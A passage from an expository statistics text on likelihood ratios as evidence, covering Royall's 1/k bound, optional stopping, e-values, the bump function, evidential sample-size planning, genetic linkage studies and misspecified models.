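Royall's urns show that no smaller bound would hold in general. If the investigator draws three balls from the mixed urn, all three are white with probability 1/8, and the ratio is then 8 in favour of the all-white urn. Any other result includes a ball that isn't white, which makes the ratio zero. M is therefore exactly 1/8 for k = 8, and with five draws it is 1/32 for k = 32. M equals 1/k only if the ratio is certain to be exactly k under the false model, which seldom happens in practice. For normally distributed data and a fixed sample size, M never exceeds 0.021 when k = 8.

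The bound limits the probability that a study will produce misleading evidence. Blume and Choi (2017), in *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints*, distinguish this from the probability that a strong result, once observed, is misleading. The diagnostic test gives a misleading positive result for only 2% of healthy people, but when one person in a thousand has the disease, about 95% of its positive results are misleading. The 95% figure depends on the prior probability of disease, which the bound does not use.

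### Checking after every observation

Suppose an investigator checks the ratio after every observation and stops as soon as it reaches k in favour of a preferred hypothesis. As Savage told Armitage, the probability of ever reaching k when that hypothesis is false is still at most 1/k, even if the sample has no maximum size. Applying the bound separately to each check would not show this, because ten limits of 1/8 add up to more than 1. Jean Ville proved the general inequality in 1939. Rohde credits the version for likelihood ratios to Robbins's *Statistical Methods Related to the Law of the Iterated Logarithm* (1970).

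The proof extends the argument about averages:

1. Suppose model 2 is true and L1/L2 currently equals r. The next observation multiplies r by a factor that averages 1, so the average of the next ratio is r. A sequence with this property is a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game.
2. When the ratio first reaches k, the investigator stops and leaves the recorded ratio unchanged from then on. Leaving it unchanged also preserves the average, so the recorded ratio still averages 1 after any number n of observations.
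3. The recorded ratio after n observations is k or more only if the investigator has stopped. By Markov's inequality, this has a probability of at most 1/k.
4. The same limit applies for every n. The probability of having stopped can grow with n, but it never passes 1/k, so the probability of ever stopping cannot pass it either.

The bound holds even if the observations are dependent, as long as each new factor in the likelihood ratio averages 1 given the data so far. By the same bound, a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair casino and cannot borrow has at most a one-in-eight chance of ever holding $8, however they decide when to leave.

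Checking repeatedly does make misleading evidence more probable, but only up to the bound. These are the figures for success probabilities of 0.75 and 0.5, with k = 8:

| Plan | Probability of strong evidence for model 1 if model 2 is true |
|---|---|
| One check, after ten trials | 0.011 |
| A check after every trial, up to ten | 0.039 |
| A check after every trial, without limit | about 0.10 |
| The 1/k bound | 0.125 |

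With unlimited trials, the probability that the ratio ever passes 8 stays below 0.125 because the ratio moves in jumps. It averages about 9.6 when it first passes 8, and the probability of passing is 1 divided by that average, or about 0.104.

An investigator who sets a maximum sample size can use a lower threshold than the general bound requires. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) compares success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 in a study of at most 150 observations. The general bound requires a threshold of 20 to hold the probability of a misleading result at 5%, but 13.15 is enough for this study. The lower threshold raises the probability of detecting a true 0.6 by about 7 percentage points. However, the threshold now depends on the planned size of the study, which Royall wanted to avoid.

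Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the ratio ever reaches k, but the evidence is the ratio's current value. If the ratio reaches 20 after 40 observations and falls back to 3 after 100, the 100 observations together favour the hypothesis by a factor of 3. Glenn Shafer insists on this distinction in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023). He regrets having said that the inequality "authorizes" investigators to continue a study as they please. He writes that a theorem cannot authorise anything, and that the right to go on using the current value needs a separate principle.

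### Why repeated significance tests behave differently

No such limit applies to repeated significance tests, as Mayo's table showed. Even a few repetitions raise the chance of a false finding. In a three-year trial of two equivalent treatments, testing at the 5% level every six months produces a false finding about 15% of the time, according to *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, a 1976 guide for medical researchers.

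This is because a fixed significance level corresponds to weaker and weaker evidence for any particular rival as the sample grows. Suppose the measurements have a standard deviation of 1, the null hypothesis is a mean of zero, and the rival is a mean of 0.5. A sample mean 1.96 standard errors above zero favours the rival by a factor of 6.8 after 16 measurements, but favours the null hypothesis by a factor of 15 after 100.

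The two criteria also set different limits for the sum of the measurements. To be significant, the sum must exceed 1.96 times the square root of n. For a ratio of 8 in favour of the rival, it must exceed 4.16 + n/4. If the true mean is zero, the sum strays from zero by amounts that grow slightly faster than the square root of n (the law of the iterated logarithm gives the exact rate), so it is sure to pass the first limit eventually. The second limit grows in proportion to n and soon becomes much larger than the sum is likely to be, so an investigator who hasn't passed it early probably never will.

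### Blume's results for sequential trials

The biostatistician Jeffrey Blume calculated how close sequential studies come to the bound in a 2008 paper, whose main results Blume and Choi restate. Let Δ be the difference between two hypothesised means, in standard deviations. If an investigator checks after every observation without limit, the probability of ever finding misleading evidence is approximately

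exp(−ρΔ)/k,

where ρ is 0.583 for normally distributed data. Blume called this the tepee function. Plotted against rival means on both sides of the true one, it peaks at 1/k and slopes away like the sides of a tent. It gives the following probabilities:

| Difference Δ | k = 8 | k = 20 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.118 | 0.047 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 0.093 | 0.037 | 0.023 |
| 1.0 | 0.070 | 0.028 | 0.017 |

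The factor exp(−ρΔ) corrects for the ratio jumping past k. When the two means are close together, each observation changes the ratio only slightly, so the ratio passes k by very little and the probability is close to the bound.

Real studies start checking late and stop when the money runs out, and Blume gives a longer formula for such a limited range of checks. With Δ = 0.5 and k = 8, an investigator who checks after each of the first 10 observations has a 0.033 probability of finding misleading evidence, which rises to 0.088 for checks after each of the first 50. Most of the risk comes from early checks, since an investigator who first checks at the 51st observation and continues indefinitely has a probability of only 0.020.

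Blume and Choi apply the theory to a trial of a drug for patients undergoing surgery for pancreatic cancer. They compare the hypothesis that the drug has no effect with the hypothesis that it multiplies the rate of recurrence by 0.415. The trial would stop when the likelihood ratio favored either hypothesis by a factor of 20, after 32 recurrences on average. The probability of misleading evidence is 0.037 under either hypothesis.

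The trial's original Bayesian design would have stopped the trial once the posterior probability of any benefit exceeded 0.95. In simulations of a useless drug, this happened in 13% of trials with at most 50 patients per group, and in 32% when Blume and Choi raised the maximum to 1,000. The corresponding rate for the likelihood design was 3.2% at the original size and could not exceed 5% at any size, because both hypotheses were simple and fixed in advance. The likelihood design was less likely to detect a drug that worked, with a probability of 0.86 compared with 0.96 for the Bayesian design. Blume and Choi attribute much of that difference to the Bayesian prior, which was equivalent to about 13 additional recurrences.

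If the investigator doesn't name a rival and instead uses whichever degree of benefit fits the data best, the ratio no longer averages 1. For example, if a fair coin is tossed twice, we can compare the best-fitting probability of heads with the true value of one half. For two heads or two tails, the best-fitting value gives the data a probability of 1 and the ratio is 4. For one of each, the ratio is 1, so the average is 2.5. Royall, and Blume in a 2002 paper, both pointed out that the best-fitting likelihoods do not form a probability distribution, because they add up to more than 1 over all possible data.

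Repeated checks do moderate harm in the cancer trial. With k = 20, the probability of finding strong evidence for some benefit of a useless drug is 0.7% if the investigator looks only at the end. It is at most 5.6% if checks begin after a tenth of the maximum sample, which would mean 450 checks in a trial of 500 patients. Starting the checks at the first of 100 recurrences raises the limit to 11.2%, although the simulated probability was 7.1%. If the trial has no maximum sample, the investigator is certain to find such misleading evidence eventually.

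Blume and Choi find these numbers reassuring, and they are for this kind of trial, where the rivals are all values of one parameter on one side of the null hypothesis. Allowing harm as well as benefit doubles the limits for sequential checking, and a richer set of rivals can make misleading evidence much more likely. With the 52 trick decks, for example, an investigator who chooses the rival after seeing a single card is certain to be misled.

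### E-values

An e-value is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 under every distribution that the null hypothesis allows. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that an e-value reaches k is at most 1/k, by Markov's inequality. A likelihood ratio with a simple null hypothesis in the denominator is an e-value, but there are many others. Statisticians have studied e-values as a subject in their own right only since about 2020.

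For example, suppose measurements lie between 0 and 1 and the null hypothesis is that their mean is 0.5. This hypothesis allows any distribution with that mean, so there is no single likelihood to put in the denominator. But we can multiply together a factor of 1 + (x − 0.5) for each measurement x. A measurement of 0.9 contributes a factor of 1.4, and one of 0.2 contributes 0.7. If the mean is 0.5, each factor averages 1 whatever the shape of the distribution, so the product is an e-value.

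In *E-values as statistical evidence*, Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) compare e-values with likelihood ratios and other measures. Like Royall, they hold that evidence comes in degrees and that a given value means the same thing at any sample size, and they aim to combine evidence by multiplication. If a trial of 50 patients gives a promising but inconclusive P-value of 0.1, and the sponsor therefore pays for 30 more patients, the usual methods of combining P-values are no longer valid, but e-values from the two batches can still be multiplied. *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021) uses this property in a method for combining clinical trials, and describes Ville's inequality as the extension of Royall's universal bound from likelihood ratios to e-values.

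If an investigator constructs a valid e-value for every fixed sample size within a single study and then stops at whichever is largest, the average at that point could exceed 1. Chugg and colleagues therefore define an e-process, a sequence whose average value at any stopping time is at most 1, provided the decision to stop depends only on data already seen. Likelihood ratios of simple hypotheses have this property automatically.

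The largest difference from Royall's theory concerns composite hypotheses. Royall would not say whether nine recoveries among 17 patients were evidence for "θ is greater than 0.2" over "θ is at most 0.2". One way to construct an e-value is to average the likelihood over the values above 0.2, with weights chosen in advance, and divide by the highest likelihood of any value up to 0.2. This ratio is never larger than the one obtained by dividing by the likelihood of a single null value, so its expected value is at most 1 whichever null value is true. With equal weights the e-value is about 33, which is strong evidence against the null hypothesis by Royall's benchmark. It is also cautious, because an e-value of 33 guarantees an error probability of at most 0.03, while the P-value for the same data is about 0.003.

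The value of 33 depends on the weights. Putting all the weight on θ = 0.5 would have given 89, and putting it all on θ = 0.9 would have given 0.045. All three are valid e-values if the analyst chose the weights before seeing the data. Chugg and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence then depends partly on the analyst, and reply that P-values and Bayesian measures have a similar problem. Their reply is fair, but Royall valued the likelihood ratio of two simple hypotheses because it leaves the analyst nothing to choose once the hypotheses are fixed.

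E-values can also provide evidence against a hypothesis without supporting any rival that somebody believes. Chugg and colleagues describe a test of random number generators that uses the file-compression program zip. If a sequence is random, no program chosen in advance is likely to shorten it much. Each bit that zip saves doubles the e-value, so saving ten bits gives an e-value of 1,024. This is formally at least partly a likelihood ratio, because the lengths of the compressed files define a rival distribution, but nobody thinks that distribution generated the sequence. The test partly answers Fletcher's complaint that likelihood methods cannot judge a hypothesis on its own.

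The corresponding disadvantage is that a small e-value need not support the null hypothesis. A likelihood ratio of 1/20 is strong evidence for the model in the denominator, but an e-value of 1/20 may only show that the analyst bet on the wrong kind of departure from the null hypothesis, as the analyst who chose 0.9 did. Royall's scheme has three possible results, while an e-value in general has only two, strong evidence against the null hypothesis or the lack of it.

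The two schools give error control different roles. Royall finds the 1/k bound reassuring but treats it only as an aid to planning, and Dennis and colleagues note that his thresholds do not come from any error rate. For e-values, the limit on error is part of the definition, and their proponents use it both before and after seeing the data. If an analyst plans to test at the 5% level, sees a striking result and reports it at the 1% level, the usual guarantee of a P-value no longer holds. Chugg and colleagues explain that with e-values, a guarantee about the expected loss from wrong decisions holds even when the data influence the choice of level.

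## How the two error probabilities change with sample size

The 1/k bound limits M equally whether a study has ten observations or ten thousand, and it doesn't limit W. An investigator planning a study needs to know the actual values of both probabilities and how they change as the sample grows. When one of the two models is true and the data are normally distributed, short formulas give these values exactly, and they hold approximately in many other problems.

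### Two normal means

Suppose the measurements are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean is zero under model 1 and Δ under model 2. (For any other standard deviation, let Δ be the difference between the means in standard deviations.) A measurement x adds

log[f1(x)/f2(x)] = Δ²/2 − Δx

to the log-likelihood ratio. If model 1 is true, x averages zero, so each measurement adds Δ²/2 on average, with a standard deviation of Δ. After n measurements, the log-likelihood ratio has a normal distribution with mean nΔ²/2 and standard deviation Δ√n. It is convenient to write c = Δ√n, which makes the mean c²/2 and the standard deviation c. The quantity c is also the distance between the two hypothesised means in standard errors of the sample mean.

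The evidence misleads if the log-likelihood ratio is −log k or less. That point lies c/2 + (log k)/c standard deviations below the mean, so

M = Φ(−c/2 − (log k)/c),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The study fails to give strong evidence for the true model if the log-likelihood ratio is below log k, so

W + M = Φ((log k)/c − c/2).

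The problem is symmetrical, and the same formulas hold if model 2 is true. These are the values for means half a standard deviation apart, with k = 8:

| Observations | c | M | W | Probability of strong evidence for the true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.938 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 0.018 | 0.682 | 0.300 |
| 17 | 2.06 | 0.021 | 0.470 | 0.509 |
| 25 | 2.50 | 0.019 | 0.319 | 0.662 |
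| 44 | 3.32 | 0.011 | 0.140 | 0.849 |
| 73 | 4.27 | 0.004 | 0.045 | 0.950 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.981 |

### Why M rises before it falls

M is four times as high with 17 observations as with 4 because a very small study can hardly produce strong evidence of any kind. As observations accumulate, the log-likelihood ratio spreads out while the threshold stays at −log k, which makes the threshold easier to cross. The (log k)/c term, which shrinks as n grows, reflects this effect. Meanwhile, the average log-likelihood ratio shifts further in favour of the true model, and it does so faster than the spread increases. The c/2 term reflects this shift. The spread matters more until the sample is large enough for the shift in the average to outweigh it.

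In an example from Strug (2018), *The evidential statistical paradigm in genetics*, the probability of misleading evidence, M, rises and then falls as the sample grows. A drug company wants to know whether the proportion of cystic fibrosis patients with a particular genotype is 0.50 or 0.51. With 100 patients, strong evidence for 0.51 is impossible at k = 8, because even if all 100 had the genotype, the ratio would be only 1.02^100, or 7.2. With 1,000 patients, the company would need to find 557 with the genotype. If the true proportion is 0.50, the probability of finding at least that many, M, is 0.0002. With 10,000 patients it would need 5,102, and M is 0.021. With 100,000 patients, M is back to about 0.0002.

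*A tutorial on Bayes Factor Design Analysis using an informed prior* describes the same pattern for Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios that average each hypothesis's likelihood over a prior distribution for its unknown parameters. In its example, when there is no true difference between two groups of 10 people and the threshold is 10, more than 99% of studies are inconclusive, so fewer than 1% can mislead.

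W + M, by contrast, always falls as the sample grows. A larger c reduces (log k)/c and increases c/2, and both changes lower the probability. As Dennis and colleagues explain, the early increase in M replaces part of a high probability of weak evidence, so it is no reason to keep a study small. Whichever model is true, correct strong results are about 12 times as likely as misleading ones with 4 observations, 25 times with 17, and 220 times with 73.

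### The peak, and Royall's bump function

M is largest when c/2 + (log k)/c is smallest. The product of these two terms is always (log k)/2, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. This happens at c = √(2 log k), where the sum is also √(2 log k). The highest possible value of M is therefore

Φ(−√(2 log k)).

| k | c at the peak | Highest M | 1/k |
|---|---|---|---|
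| 8 | 2.04 | 0.021 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 2.45 | 0.007 | 0.050 |
| 32 | 2.63 | 0.004 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The formula for the peak doesn't include Δ or n, so the peak is the same for every pair of normal means. Rohde shows that it is lower than 1/k by a factor of at least 2√(π log k), which is 5.1 for k = 8 and 6.6 for k = 32. At the peak, the average log-likelihood ratio, c²/2, equals log k, so the study has exactly a 50% chance of giving strong evidence for the true model.

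In a 2000 paper, Royall held the sample size fixed and plotted M against the rival mean. When the rival mean equals the true mean, the ratio is always 1, so it cannot mislead. As the rival mean moves away from the true mean in either direction, M rises to a peak at √(2 log k) standard errors, then falls toward zero. Royall called this curve the bump function.

A larger sample makes the bumps narrower and moves them closer to the true mean, but leaves their height unchanged. With k = 8, the rival most likely to mislead is about half a standard deviation from the truth at 17 observations and a tenth of a standard deviation away at 416, and its M is 0.021 in both cases. As the sample grows, M for any fixed rival eventually falls toward zero, but there is always some closer rival at the peak.

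The peak also explains why, in Blume and Choi's cancer trial, a single look at the end would have a 0.7% probability of giving strong evidence that a useless drug has some degree of benefit, since 0.7% is the height of the bump for k = 20. The rival at the peak requires the least extreme sample mean for strong support, so if the data strongly support any rival on the same side, they also strongly support this one. Searching among all the rivals on one side is therefore no more likely to mislead than naming the worst of them in advance. Searching both sides doubles the probability, and neither probability shrinks as the sample grows.

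### Why other models give the same curve

Royall showed that the bump function also describes M in large samples for many models that are not normal. Take a family of distributions with one parameter, whose true value is θ0. Close to θ0, the logarithm of the likelihood is nearly a parabola. Changing the parameter from θ0 to θ0 + d changes the log-likelihood by approximately

dU − d²nI/2,

where U is the slope of the log-likelihood at θ0 and I is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply one observation discriminates between neighbouring parameter values. U is a sum of n independent terms, each with mean 0 and variance I. By the central limit theorem, it is approximately √(nI) times a standard normal variable Z. If we now let c be the size of d√(nI), the change is approximately cZ − c²/2 (the sign of d makes no difference, because Z is symmetrical). In the normal example, the log-likelihood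 ratio in favour of the false mean has exactly this form, so M must follow the same curve.

Baskurt and Strug (2016), in *A composite likelihood ratio approach to the analysis of correlated binary data*, state the main conditions for the curve. The observations must be independent and come from the same distribution, the model must be smooth, and the number of parameters must stay fixed as the sample grows. The derivation also requires θ0 to lie inside the range of possible values, not at its edge, and the rival to be within a few standard errors of θ0. The model family must include the true distribution, since a wrong model generally needs an adjustment before the curve applies.

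Without smoothness, M can be well above the peak of the bump function. Suppose measurements are spread evenly between zero and an unknown maximum, and a rival hypothesis puts the maximum about 2.1% too low. The probability that 100 measurements all fall below the rival maximum is 0.979 to the power 100, or about 1/8. If they do, the likelihood ratio favours the rival by a factor of 8. M is therefore 1/8, six times the peak of the bump function, and some rival gives this value at every sample size. The parabola is a poor approximation here because the likelihood drops abruptly to zero once the proposed maximum is below the largest measurement.

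For any two simple hypotheses, close together or not, Dennis and colleagues apply the central limit theorem directly to the log-likelihood ratio. If model 1 is true, each observation adds K12 on average, where K12 is short for the divergence K(f1, f2). Let σ1 be the standard deviation of a single observation's contribution. Then, approximately,

M1 = Φ(−(log k + nK12)/(σ1√n)),

W1 + M1 = Φ((log k − nK12)/(σ1√n)).

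If model 2 is true, K21 and σ2 replace K12 and σ1. For two normal means, K12 = Δ²/2 and σ1 = Δ, which gives the earlier formulas. M1 is highest at n = (log k)/K12, the sample size at which the average log-likelihood ratio reaches the threshold. Its maximum value is Φ(−2√(K12 log k)/σ1).

In the earlier comparison of success probabilities of 0.75 and 0.5, K12 is 0.131 and σ1 is 0.476, while K21 is 0.144 and σ2 is 0.549. With k = 8, the formulas give M1 a peak of 0.014 at about 16 trials and M2 a peak of 0.023 at about 14 trials. The peaks differ from each other, and from 0.021, because these models are not close together. Dennis and colleagues note that a planner can make M1 and M2 equal by setting different thresholds for the two models.

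The approximation is inaccurate in small samples. For ten trials it gives an M1 of 0.012 and an M2 of 0.021, but the exact values are 0.020 and 0.011, so it gets their order wrong. For 100 trials it gives an M2 of 0.0014, while the exact value is 0.0018. The central limit theorem describes the middle of a distribution better than its tails, and M is a tail probability.

For discrete data such as counts, the probabilities follow a jagged line around the steadily falling curve that the formula implies. For example, W2 + M2 rises from 0.041 for 65 trials to 0.054 for 66. Strong evidence for model 2 requires 39 successes or fewer in both cases, and the extra trial makes so few successes less likely. A planner should therefore check a few neighbouring sample sizes.

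### Choosing a sample size

Suppose an investigator expects a difference of half a standard deviation, uses k = 8, and wants W + M to be at most 0.05. The standard normal variable falls below −1.645 with probability 0.05, so c/2 − (log k)/c must be at least 1.645. Writing z for 1.645 and solving for c gives

c = z + √(z² + 2 log k), and n = c²/Δ².

With k = 8, c is 4.26 and n is 72.8, so the investigator needs 73 observations, and M is 0.004. Halving the difference to a quarter of a standard deviation would quadruple the sample to about 291.

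Setting k = 1 in the same formula gives c = 2z and n = 43.3. Rounded up to 44, this is the conventional sample size for a one-sided test with both error rates at 5%. With equal error rates, the test picks whichever mean is closer to the sample mean, which is the model with the higher likelihood, however small the margin.

With 44 observations, this test picks the wrong model in 4.9% of studies. The likelihood ratio favours the wrong model by 8 or more in only 1.1% of studies, so more than three quarters of the errors come from ratios that Royall would call weak. In another 10% of studies, the test picks the right model on weak evidence. Increasing the sample to 73 observations would raise the probability of strong evidence for the true model from 85% to 95% and reduce the test's error rate to 1.6%.

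Whether the extra 29 observations are worth collecting depends on the purpose of the study. Someone who only has to choose between the two models, and can tolerate a 5% error rate, does not need them. They are more useful to an investigator who wants to publish a ratio that other people will combine with their own priors or with later data.

The gap is also large for the most common design, which has a 5% significance level and 80% power (the probability of detecting a real effect). For the same difference, Rohde finds that a one-sided test with this design needs 25 observations, which gives a W + M of 0.34. Reducing W + M to 0.20 takes 38 observations. With 25, a sample mean that just reaches significance favours the rival by a factor of 2.7. Strug notes that at conventional significance levels, power is always higher than the probability of strong evidence, so samples chosen for power are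 too small to give strong evidence with the same probability. *An Introduction to Evidential Sample Size Calculations* (Strug, Rohde and Corey, 2007) provides replacement calculations for several common designs, including comparisons of two means, proportions, repeated measurements and survival data.

Weak evidence determines the sample size in all these plans. With k = 8, M never exceeds 0.021, so even a single observation satisfies a requirement that M be at most 0.05. A limit of 0.01 allows any study with 5 or fewer observations, or with 48 or more, but a study with 5 would be inconclusive 90% of the time. When a study is large enough to make weak evidence uncommon, misleading evidence is already rare. M determines the sample size only if the investigator sets a very strict limit on it, such as 0.001, which takes 118 observations with k = 8. Raising the threshold to 32 meets that limit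 with fewer observations, because a plan with W + M at 0.05 then needs 91 and has an M of 0.0009.

Weak evidence is also the easier of the two errors to correct. An investigator can see that a ratio is weak and collect more data, but cannot tell from the ratio itself whether it is misleading. Studies that allow for collecting more data when the ratio is weak can be much smaller on average. In Blume and Choi's cancer trial, the number of recurrences serves as n, and Δ is half the logarithm of the ratio of recurrence rates, or 0.44. A trial of fixed size with k = 20 would need about 110 recurrences to bring W + M down to 0.05. The sequential design needs only 32 on average, but its M is 0.037, compared with 0.0016 for the fixed design.

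### Linkage and association studies

Genetics was an obvious field for these methods because geneticists already used a fixed threshold for the likelihood ratio. In linkage studies, they search for a disease gene by finding a marker, a known position on a chromosome, that families pass on together with the disease. The recombination fraction is the probability that the marker and the disease gene are separated when a parent passes them on. It is 0.5 if the two are unlinked and close to 0 if they are close together on a chromosome. Since the 1950s, geneticists have reported the lod score, the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio for linkage. They usually require a score of 3, which corresponds to k = 1,000.

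Strug recounts that the original argument for this threshold assumed two simple hypotheses, a recombination fraction of 0.5 and a chosen value near 0. In 2006, she and Susan Hodge explicitly compared two simple hypotheses, recombination fractions of 0.5 and 0. They measured the evidence by the lod score alone and planned studies using M and W instead of conventional error rates.

The calculation is simplest if geneticists can see directly whether each child inherited a recombination. Each child without one is twice as probable under complete linkage as under no linkage, like a white ball from Royall's urns, and a single recombination rules out complete linkage. Ten children without a recombination give a ratio of 1,024, or a lod score just above 3. If there is no linkage, this happens with probability 1/1,024, so M is close to the 1/k bound and ten times the peak of the bump function. The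 bump function does not apply here because a recombination fraction of 0 is at the edge of the possible range.

If the rival is a less extreme recombination fraction of 0.1, each child without a recombination multiplies the ratio by 1.8, and each child with one multiplies it by 0.2. With 20 children and k = 1,000, M is 0.0002 if there is no linkage, but if the fraction is 0.1, the study fails to give strong evidence for it 32% of the time. With 40 children, M falls to 0.00002 and the failure rate to 4%. Here too, the required number of children depends on the chance of weak evidence.

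Geneticists also test many positions at once, and each test is another opportunity to be misled. The probability of at least one misleading result among N tests is at most N times M. Strug applies this to 222 genetic variants near a gene that may affect a bowel obstruction in newborns with cystic fibrosis. With k = 1,000 the highest possible M is 0.0001, so the limit for the whole region is about 0.022. She also calculates M and W for one variant in a sample of 5,869 patients. The hypothesis of no effect, an odds ratio of 1, is true, and the rival is that each copy of the variant multiplies the odds of the obstruction by 1.1, 1.2 or 1.3:

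| k | M, rival 1.1 | W, rival 1.1 | M, rival 1.2 | W, rival 1.2 | M, rival 1.3 | W, rival 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0204 | 0.538 | 0.0085 | 0.099 | 0.0013 | 0.012 |
| 32 | 0.0028 | 0.808 | 0.0028 | 0.192 | 0.0005 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 0.930 | 0.0010 | 0.292 | 0.0002 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000 | 0.997 | 0.0001 | 0.536 | 0.0000 | 0.099 |

Strug concludes that raising the evidence threshold k is generally counterproductive, because it only slightly reduces M, the probability of misleading evidence, and makes weak evidence much more common. She prefers collecting more data, which eventually reduces both error probabilities. On this view, when geneticists replicate a finding in a new sample, they are already making the right adjustment for multiple tests, provided they combine the new data with the old.

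This is good advice for a few hundred variants, but less so for a search of the whole genome. With a million independent tests, M must be about 0.00000005 to keep the overall limit at 0.05. For the rival of 1.2, the bump function implies that this would take roughly 37,000 patients with k = 1,000. Weak evidence would already be very rare in much smaller studies, so M would determine the number of patients needed. If k were raised to about 375,000, some 22,000 patients would be enough, with W + M at 0.05. Both patient numbers are rough, since the normal approximation is least reliable so far into the tail. But raising k in this way makes the threshold depend on how many variants the investigators search, and Royall wanted the standard for strong evidence to be the same in every study.

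## What counts as an error when neither model is true

The sample sizes in these plans are right only if one of the two models generated the data. When both models are wrong, the definitions of M and W no longer apply, because there is no true model for the evidence to favour. Dennis and colleagues instead ask which model is closer to the true process g, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Investigators can still calculate the likelihood ratio in the same way, because it also estimates which model is closer.

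### The ratio as an estimate of closeness

Each observation x contributes log[f1(x)/f2(x)] to the log-likelihood ratio. To find the average contribution over data from g, we add and subtract log g(x):

log[f1(x)/f2(x)] = log[g(x)/f2(x)] − log[g(x)/f1(x)].

Averaged over data from g, log[g(x)/f2(x)] is the divergence K(g, f2), and log[g(x)/f1(x)] is K(g, f1). The average contribution of an observation is therefore

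K(g, f2) − K(g, f1) = ΔK.

This divergence difference, ΔK, is positive when model 1 is closer to the true process and negative when model 2 is. As the sample grows, the log-likelihood ratio divided by n converges to ΔK. If ΔK is positive, the evidence for model 1 keeps growing even though model 1 is false. If model 1 is true, K(g, f1) is zero and ΔK equals K12, so the earlier theory is a special case.

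The investigator doesn't need to know g, because log g cancels. For the same reason, the data show only the difference between the two divergences. Divergences of 0.02 and 0.04 give the same ΔK as divergences of 5.02 and 5.04, so a large ratio cannot show that either model is close to the truth.

The statistician Subhash Lele used this idea in 2004 to define an evidence function. This is a statistic that estimates from data which of two models is closer to the true process, with error probabilities that shrink to zero as the sample grows. The log-likelihood ratio is the evidence function when closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Misleading evidence now means a ratio of at least k in favour of the model farther from the truth, and its probability is M′. Weak evidence is still a ratio between 1/k and k, and its probability is W′.

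### Formulas for M′ and W′

Suppose model 1 is closer, so that ΔK is positive, and let σg be the standard deviation of a single observation's contribution over data from g. The central limit theorem applies as before, so the earlier formulas for M1 and W1 hold with ΔK in place of K12 and σg in place of σ1. Approximately,

M′ = Φ(−(log k + nΔK)/(σg√n)),

W′ + M′ = Φ((log k − nΔK)/(σg√n)).

If model 2 is closer, the same formulas hold with the absolute value of ΔK.

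As the sample grows, M′ and W′ both go to zero unless ΔK is zero. Like M1, M′ first rises, and it peaks when n is log k divided by the size of ΔK. Strong evidence for the closer model is always more probable than strong evidence for the other one. M′ depends only on the sizes of ΔK and σg, so neither model has a special status in the formulas.

However, the investigator can no longer calculate the error probabilities in advance. If one of the models is true, f1 and f2 determine K12, K21 and the standard deviations, which give M and W for any sample size. But ΔK and σg depend on g, which nobody knows. Taper and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Global and Local Uncertainty of Scientific Evidence*, describe the likelihood ratio under misspecification as "detached" from error probabilities that rely on the models, which leaves it as a measure of relative plausibility. The investigator can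 estimate ΔK and σg from the mean and standard deviation of the observed contributions once there are data, but not when planning a first study.

### An example with success probabilities

Dennis and colleagues illustrate the difference with the two models from the earlier ten-trial example. The success probability is 0.75 under model 1 and 0.5 under model 2, but this time the true value is 0.65. As before, a success adds 0.405 to the log-likelihood ratio and a failure subtracts 0.693, so

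ΔK = 0.65 × 0.405 − 0.35 × 0.693 = 0.021.

Model 1 is slightly closer to the true process, with a divergence of 0.025 compared with 0.046 for model 2, so the difference ΔK is 0.021. The standard deviation σg is 0.524, about 25 times ΔK. If model 1 were true, the average contribution would be K12 = 0.131, more than six times ΔK.

These are the values that the normal approximation gives for k = 8, together with the probability that a conventional one-sided 5% test rejects model 1 in favour of model 2:

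| Trials | M′ | W′ | Strong evidence for model 1 | 5% test rejects model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.160 | 0.563 | 0.276 | 0.328 |
| 100 | 0.213 | 0.286 | 0.501 | 0.727 |
| 500 | 0.142 | 0.095 | 0.763 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.082 | 0.045 | 0.873 | above 0.999 |
| 2,000 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.955 | above 0.999 |
| 5,000 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.997 | above 0.999 |

M′ peaks at 0.213 after about 99 trials, above the 1/k bound of 0.125 that would hold if either model were true. With 500 trials, the evidence is still misleading about one time in seven and weak about one time in ten.

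If model 1 were true, about 64 trials would bring W1 + M1 down to 0.05. With a true value of 0.65, a study of 64 trials misleads with probability 0.21 and gives weak evidence with probability 0.36, so an investigator who assumed that one of the models was true would underestimate both probabilities. Bringing W′ + M′ down to 0.05 would take nearly 1,900 trials. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, describe the same slowing when the candidates are 0.2 and 0.8. If the true value is 0.6, the data eventually favour 0.8, but only in a much larger sample than if 0.8 were true.

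### Why the 5% test rejects the better model

In the table, the test rejects the closer model more often as the sample grows, until it does so nearly every time. This happens because a conventional test sets its cutoff by assuming that model 1 is true. Under that assumption, the log-likelihood ratio after 500 trials would average 500 × 0.131 = 65.4 and fall below 47.9 in only 5% of studies. The test therefore rejects model 1 whenever the log-likelihood ratio is below 47.9, which happens with 359 successes or fewer.

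With a true success probability of 0.65, the average result is 325 successes. The log-likelihood ratio is then 10.5, so the data favour model 1 over model 2 by a factor of about 35,000. But 10.5 is far below 47.9, so the test rejects model 1 in favour of model 2.

More data make this worse, because the cutoff grows by about K12 per observation and the actual log-likelihood ratio by only ΔK. Dennis and colleagues write α′ for the probability that a 5% test rejects model 1 when model 1 is closer. Approximately,

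α′ = Φ((√n(K12 − ΔK) − 1.645σ1)/σg).

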